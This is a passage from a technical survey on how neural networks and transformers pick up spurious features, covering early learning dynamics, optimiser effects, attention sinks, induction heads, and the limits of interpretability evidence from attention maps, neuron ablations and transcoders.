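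The exceptions make this cue weaker than a perfect companion. Averaged over both classes, the push on the plant pattern's output weight is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ times what it would be if plants occurred behind every bird and no airplane. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of the same form for networks that stay close to linear in their weights. Early in training, the spurious feature is learned faster if

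$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. For $\alpha = 0.9$, the spurious feature has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core one.

### What happens to the exceptions

Once a model relies on plants, it makes its largest errors on the exceptions, which are airplanes in front of plants and birds on a blank background. The gradients from those airplanes push the plant's output weight back down. But the exceptions contradict the plant rule, much like the flipped labels of Magen and colleagues, so the model can also memorise them by fitting noise and continue to rely on plants.

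The Waterbirds dataset, which pairs types of bird with land or water backgrounds, provides some evidence of this. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a larger gap between training and test accuracy for rare combinations of bird and background than for common ones, as one would expect if the network had memorised the rare examples.

Whether the spurious feature persists also depends on how hard the core feature is to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a label that depends on whether two bits differ. Neither bit alone predicts the label, but a spurious feature correlates with it directly. In a two-layer ReLU network, the spurious feature competes with and eventually suppresses the core feature.

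The optimiser also affects whether a model keeps a spurious feature. In the experiments of *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), both plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam picked up a spurious feature early. SGD kept it while gradually learning some of the core feature, whereas Adam soon dropped it in favour of the core feature. These proofs and experiments do not cover how attention learns. The score gradient suggests that attention would amplify whichever feature the output weights learn first, but a theorem on imperfect companions in a trained softmax layer would also have to account for the exceptions.

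### Shortcuts in trained transformers

Experiments show that attention in trained models can settle on spurious tokens. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used actors' names in film reviews as controlled shortcuts, much like "Paris" and "Rome" in the four short reviews. It identified specific attention heads that focus on the names and push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. Switching off these heads reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut. This intervention is stronger evidence than an attention map because it measures how the heads affect the prediction.

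Comparable work on images is at an earlier stage. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for such heads in a chest X-ray model and reports no known earlier study that identified a circuit for a spurious correlation in a medical vision transformer.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measured reliance on tokens without using attention. They removed one of an image's 196 patches at a time and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. They divided the largest fall caused by removing a patch outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall caused by removing a patch inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lay outside the box.

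The comparison covered three models with the same architecture and 26,317 ImageNet pictures that all three classified correctly. The average ratio was 0.64 for the model trained with labels, 0.35 for the one pretrained without labels using DINO, and 0.68 for the one pretrained without labels using masked autoencoding. The training method therefore affects which tokens a model uses, even when the architecture and answers are the same. In some pictures, the most influential patches showed a watermark. For ping-pong balls, which may fill only a single patch, the average ratio was between 3.2 and 4.8, depending on the model.

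A high ratio does not always indicate a spurious cue, since some bounding boxes miss part of the object. The ratio can also be too low: if 40 patches show the same foliage, removing one changes little because the other 39 still carry the pattern.

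## How far the theory describes trained language models

Unlike the networks in most of the theorems, trained language models have many layers and heads, residual connections and normalisation, and they learn from natural text, usually with Adam. Some of these differences leave early training much as the theorems describe it. Others change which tokens attention selects or how quickly it concentrates.

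### The first steps on natural text

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) removes several simplifications at once. Its model can have up to $\sqrt{T}/4$ attention layers for texts of $T$ tokens, which allows 11 layers for 2,048 tokens. The model has residual connections, trainable relative positions and a causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. All the weights train together to predict the next token of real text. Each layer still has only one head and a merged query-key matrix, every word has its own coordinate, and the model has no MLP or normalisation.

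If all weights start near zero, each gradient is a sum of terms with different numbers of small factors. The term with the fewest factors, called the leading term, dominates at first. After $s$ full-batch steps of size $\eta$, the leading terms give

$$W_O \approx s\eta\,\bar B, \qquad V \approx \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^{\top}\bar B^{\top}, \qquad W \approx \left[3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right]\eta^4\,\bar Q.$$

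Here $W_O$ converts the last layer's output into scores for the next word. It is not the MLP matrix of Li and colleagues or the usual attention projection. $V$ is a layer's value matrix and $W$ its query-key matrix. The barred matrices are statistics of the training text and are the same for every layer. The coefficient $\binom{s}{k}$ is zero until step $k$, so the output matrix starts to move at the first step, the value matrices at the second and attention at the third. So the output weights still learn before attention in a model with several layers and residual connections.

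Im and colleagues build the leading terms from three tables of associations between words. The first is the bigram mapping,

$$\bar B_{ij} = P(i)\left(P(j \mid i) - \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of word $i$, $P(j \mid i)$ is the chance that word $j$ comes next, and $n$ is the size of the vocabulary. If "red" makes up 0.1% of the text and "ball" follows it 20% of the time, the entry is about 0.0002. A word that is ten times rarer but has the same successors gets entries a tenth as large, so frequent words shape the output matrix first.

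The interchangeability mapping, $\bar B^{\top}\bar B$, links words that tend to follow the same words. In TinyStories, it links "happy" to "sad" and "excited". The context mapping, $\bar\Phi$, records which words tend to occur anywhere earlier in the text, and links "fish" to "pond", "lake" and "boat".

The attention term $\bar Q$ combines these tables. Suppose the model has to predict "pond" in "the fish swam in the pond", so the query is the second "the". For each earlier word, the combined table measures how often that word precedes "pond" or interchangeable words such as "lake". Under uniform attention, the gradient of a word's attention score is this value minus the average over all the earlier words. The value for "fish" is above average, so its score rises. But the score is for the word pair "the" and "fish", and "the" precedes all kinds of nouns, so the final entry is an average over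 all of them.

### How long the match lasts

To test the theory, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and texts of 200 words. With their smaller step size of 0.005, the theorem covers only the first five training steps. Its error bound for attention is also larger than the leading term at every step size the theorem allows, so the evidence that attention follows the leading term comes from the experiments.

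They measured the cosine similarity between the learned matrices and the leading terms over 100 epochs, or about 3,200 steps. They also removed each matrix's leading term from a model trained with steps ten times larger, whose loss was 5.349 before the removal:

| Weights | First moves at step | Lowest cosine, small steps | Loss after removal, large steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.998 | 8.29 |
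| Value | 2 | 0.999 | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| Attention | 3 | 0.999 | 5.35 to 5.36 |

With the larger steps, every matrix still had a cosine of at least 0.9 with its leading term after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. At 0.7, the leading term accounts for about half of a matrix's squared size. By epoch 100, the loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 210. So the match lasts far longer than the theorem guarantees, but the model still predicts text poorly at the end of the test.

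In the run with small steps, the attention matrices match the theory about as closely as the other matrices do. In the run with large steps, removing the leading term from attention hardly changes the predictions, while removing it from the output matrix makes them worse than uniform guessing. Im and colleagues expected this difference because the attention matrices are the last to change and change the least. A close match between theory and weights therefore does not show that those weights matter to the model's output.

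They also compared the leading terms with Pythia-1.4B, a language model with MLPs, many heads and normalisation. They could not read word-to-word weights directly from such a model, so they fed in one token at a time and compared the similarities between tokens at each layer with those the theory predicts. Early in training, the agreement was strong in every layer for the token representations, and in every layer but the first for attention. It then weakened gradually, starting in the earlier layers.

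This comparison averages over heads and uses no running text, so it does not test which words the heads attend to in a sentence. Any method that learns which words occur together would produce such similarities, regardless of its gradients. The three-layer experiment is more specific evidence for the theory, and the Pythia comparison shows that the same associations are present early in a realistic model.

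### Depth, heads, residual connections and normalisation

At the start of training, depth makes no difference to the leading terms, but the layers later diverge. In Pythia-1.4B, the heads in layer 13 of 24 became different from one another sooner than those in layers 2 and 24, and layer 2 was slower to learn the leading-term associations. Deeper models also develop circuits that need more than one layer, such as an induction head and the earlier head it depends on. A one-layer theorem can therefore describe how a layer starts to learn, but not its role in the trained model.

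Residual connections change what the output weights learn first. While the value matrices are still zero, the residual connection passes the current token directly to the output matrix, so the model learns a bigram rule: which token usually follows the current one. Without that connection, uniform attention would supply an average of the context, and the output weights would learn which words occur together, as in the translation models of Snell and colleagues. The order in which the weights learn stays the same, but the bigram rule can slow down the learning of attention, as Musat and colleagues found for induction heads.

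Normalisation is the least understood omission. These studies include models with and without it, but none varies it alone. It plausibly affects the cycle of focus and dilution, in which rare tokens' embeddings shrink and their attention is no longer concentrated on the most frequent token. If a layer rescales every token to a fixed length before attention, shrinking an embedding no longer reduces its scores. The cycle would then need another cause or would not occur. Training the same small model with and without normalisation could settle this.

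### Sign descent and Adam

Plain gradient descent moves a weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as those with large ones. Sign descent, a simpler version of Adam, moves every weight up or down by the same amount.

Sign descent can favor noise in cases where plain gradient descent favors the signal. Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with a signal token and a noise token. The signal occupies one coordinate and has length 1. Each noise token has 100 random coordinates that no other example uses, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its length is about 2. Under plain gradient descent, all 100 examples contribute to the change in the signal's contribution, for a total of 100, while a noise token's contribution changes by about 4, from its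 own example. Under sign descent, each weight moves by one step regardless of how many examples agree. The signal has a single weight, while 100 weights read the noise token, so the noise token's contribution changes by about 16 times as much.

*On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this competition in a model with one attention layer and a linear output. The value matrix learns the noise within about two steps. The query and key weights then align with the noise, and the noise determines the direction of their response to the signal. Attention stays close to uniform through these stages, which took 40 steps in the paper's example run. It then shifts to the noise token in every training example, first for noise queries and later for signal queries. The training loss falls exponentially, but the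 test loss stays high.

Output weights learn before attention here too, but attention ends up on the wrong token. The theorem alone does not show that the optimiser causes this, because it assumes that, with $n$ training examples, the norm of the noise tokens is at least of order $n^2$ times that of the signal. With noise that strong, $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at most of order $1/n^3$, and plain gradient descent would also overfit harmfully by the criterion of Jiang and colleagues. The theorem also concerns the test loss, whereas the share of misclassified examples depends on the size of the initial weights.

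The experiments are better evidence about the optimiser. On handwritten digits with added noise, plain gradient descent had a lower test loss than sign descent at every noise level, and Adam was also more sensitive to noise than plain gradient descent. On the synthetic data, Adam went through similar stages to sign descent, but with the momentum settings common in practice, one of the late changes in the query weights did not occur. Li, Huang and colleagues suspect that momentum explains the difference.

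Adam does not always have this effect, and attention need not be the reason for its popularity. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tuned Adam and SGD with momentum on language, images, genomes and graphs. SGD tended to reach the lower training loss with small batches and Adam with large ones, and the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on the data and the architecture. In a 50-million-parameter language model with a batch size of 1,024, SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's. The difference was about 10% when they replaced attention with gated convolutions, so the gap does not require softmax attention.

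The gap between Adam and SGD also persisted on genomes with five almost equally common tokens, so it doesn't require a few tokens to dominate the data. These experiments measured the loss, not what attention learned, so a model trained with Adam could reach a lower loss than one trained with SGD and still attend to different tokens.

### How fast attention concentrates on text

In the simplified calculation for the majority-vote model, every irrelevant token scores below the relevant one by the same amount, and the attention left on irrelevant tokens falls in proportion to $1/t$. Natural text also contains near-ties, in which two tokens are almost equally relevant. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) show in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* that near-ties make learning much slower.

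Let $\beta$ be the standard deviation of a head's attention scores. Multiplying all the scores by a larger factor makes the softmax more decisive, except on inputs where the two best tokens are nearly tied. If the data contain near-ties of every size down to zero, the share of inputs on which the softmax is still undecided is proportional to $1/\beta$, and so is the loss that attention causes. Gradient descent on this loss gives

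$$\frac{d\beta}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta \propto \tau^{1/3} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{loss} \propto \tau^{-1/3},$$

where $\tau$ is the sum of all step sizes so far. Training eight times as long therefore only halves this part of the loss, whereas in the majority-vote calculation it would cut the leftover attention to about an eighth. The toy model of Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore behaved similarly with SGD and Adam.

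They then examined Pythia and OLMo language models. In Pythia-12B, many heads in the later layers had sharply peaked attention, and the data contained near-ties. Late in training, the scores of some attention heads grew roughly as $\tau^{1/3}$, while the scores in the final softmax over the vocabulary did not. The loss also fell with an exponent close to one third, after they fitted and subtracted the part that training cannot remove.

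One experiment separated the effects of the attention softmax and the output softmax by training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to copy another model's final scores directly, without the output softmax. The output layer's scores levelled off, but those of some attention heads kept growing. This supports the prediction that attention keeps concentrating long after other parts have settled. The experiment measured the size of the scores but not which tokens received them, so it does not show that attention concentrates on relevant tokens.

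### Following heads through pretraining

Many heads in trained models are attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token of the text, whatever it is, even though that token is of little use for predicting the next word. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked attention sinks and induction heads across ten checkpoints of each of three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. By the end of training, 52% to 81% of all heads were attention sinks, although the lowest two layers never had any.

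Induction heads formed before attention sinks. In OLMo, induction heads had formed by 23 billion training tokens, and the share of heads that were sinks later jumped from 7% to 70% between the checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. OLMoE had induction heads at its earliest published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, but its share of sinks reached half only by 419 billion. In Pythia, the share of sinks rose gradually.

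The theorems on label-relevant tokens do not predict these sinks. They assume data in which a relevant token is usually present. In a language model, the context may contain nothing relevant to a head's query, but the softmax weights must still sum to one, so the head places weight on other tokens.

The set of induction heads also changes during training. Of all the heads in either the early or the final set, only about a third were in both. Some heads that had been strong early on lost their induction pattern, and others developed one later. When Xu removed groups of heads, those that had become attention sinks no longer mattered to the induction task. Those that had come to attend to earlier copies of the current token still mattered, although they no longer met the test for induction patterns.

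Attention heads that do more abstract matching develop later than induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked seven Pythia models over eight checkpoints and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate, appeared at around step 16,000 and continued to strengthen until the end of training. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept improving afterward.

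*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) studied how OLMo-7B completes facts such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", using 40 checkpoints from 20 to 838 billion training tokens, plus the final model. The number of attention heads that contributed to these sentences rose from 113 to 423, out of 1,024. At first, nearly all were general heads, which contributed throughout the sentence. The number of heads that contributed only to the answers to particular facts rose from 11 to 99.

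The answer-specific heads were also the least stable. The overlap between those at the last of the 40 checkpoints and those in the final model was only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. About 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate the two, so the low overlap does not show that the heads change quickly. The MLP layers kept their roles more consistently. Hakimi and colleagues assigned all these roles by tracing contributions through the network and did not test them by removing heads.

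*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), another study of pretraining, found that some heads that helped interpret ambiguous nouns lost influence as other heads, sometimes in the same layer, took over. Finding a head with the right pattern at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the finished model will use that head. In the one-layer theorems, by contrast, a weight that has begun to grow on the relevant pattern usually keeps that role.

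### Neurons in trained models

The theorems on specialisation predict neurons whose weights align with one pattern. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, instead measured how neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models affect predictions. The models mainly had 774 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average and ranked the neurons by how much the loss on rare tokens changed. About 1% of the neurons had an exceptionally large effect and formed a plateau at the top of the ranking. The ranking for more common tokens had no such plateau.

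These rare-token neurons tended to be active together. Removing a selected attention head affected them no more than removing a random one, but removing all the heads in a layer reduced their activity by 45% to 50%, so they seem to get input from many heads. Liu, Wang and Li also conclude that the neurons do not form separate modules, but the evidence is mixed. A measure of how strongly the neurons divide into groups was at least 1.5 times as high as for random neurons in all five models, although the difference was statistically significant in only one.

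The replacement test shows that these neurons affect the prediction of rare tokens, but not that each one responds to a particular rare token. The test pools all the rare tokens and ranks neurons by the absolute change in loss, so a neuron that makes the correct token less likely can rank as high as one that makes it more likely. The term "rare-token neuron" describes this effect and does not imply that the neuron is specialised or monosemantic in the sense of the MLP experiments.

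Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often analyse an MLP with a transcoder instead. A transcoder is a separate network, trained after the language model, that imitates an MLP layer using a large set of hidden units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the features of 13 transcoders with the neurons of the MLP layers they imitate in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Some features closely matched a single neuron in both their incoming and outgoing weights. These features were a small part of most transcoders' feature sets, but in late layers they accounted for about half of all feature activity.

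Neuron features were also more reproducible. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the researchers trained two transcoders with about 260,000 features each from different random starts. About 20,400 features appeared in both, and about 12,600 of those were neuron features. The other features varied more from run to run, perhaps partly because training had changed them less. In transcoders trained to keep only the 64 most active features for each token, the features that matched no neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting weights, compared with close to zero for neuron features.

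With another training method, JumpReLU, most features that were ever active turned far from their starting direction, whether or not they matched a neuron. So features that match no neuron do not always stay close to where they started. More importantly, this result describes how the transcoder trains. It does not show how far the language model's own neurons moved during pretraining, so it cannot confirm or refute the theory of lucky neurons.

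A neuron can look monosemantic in a list of its top examples and still respond to unrelated inputs at lower activations. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked only at the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, neurons scored about as interpretable as transcoder features on an automated test. When they sampled from the whole range of activations, neurons did clearly worse. In one prompt about translating the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each also responded to other things, and no neuron dedicated to red.

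### What an attention map or a preferred input can show

An attention map shows how much weight a head gives each position. A position's effect on the model's output also depends on its value vector and on how later layers respond. For example, if one token receives 90% of the attention and has a value of 0, while another receives 10% and has a value of 5, the head's output of 0.5 comes entirely from the second token. An attention sink may behave like the first token. In deeper layers, the vector at the position of a word such as "fish" already contains information from other words, so attention to that position is not necessarily attention to the word itself.

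A neuron's preferred inputs have similar limits. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that neuron activations could distinguish texts with a given phrase from texts without it almost perfectly. Yet the text that most strongly activated the selected neuron almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the most strongly activating text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. A neuron's activity can thus carry information about a phrase even if the neuron mainly responds to something else. Neither finding shows whether later layers use that information.

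Changing only one word in the input can show whether a model uses that word. Suppose a review classifier attends to "Paris" in "good film Paris" and predicts a positive label. If replacing "Paris" with "Rome" reverses the prediction, the classifier uses the name. Repeating the replacement with a particular head switched off can show whether that head carries the name's influence. If the name no longer makes a difference, but the model still responds to "good" and "bad", the head is part of the route from the name to the label.

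Removing a component can also give misleading results. Setting a neuron to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so it can be better to substitute the neuron's average activation, as Liu, Wang and Li did. Removing an important head may have little effect if other heads carry the same information or compensate for the loss. Removing groups of heads, as Xu did, can reveal this redundancy.

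A large effect from removing a component does not show that the component has only one function. For example, 28 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B are important for adding numbers. Removing the contributions of the matching features in a transcoder reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. This is strong evidence that the model's arithmetic depends on what those neurons compute. Testing whether they serve only arithmetic would require measuring how much the same removal harms unrelated tasks.
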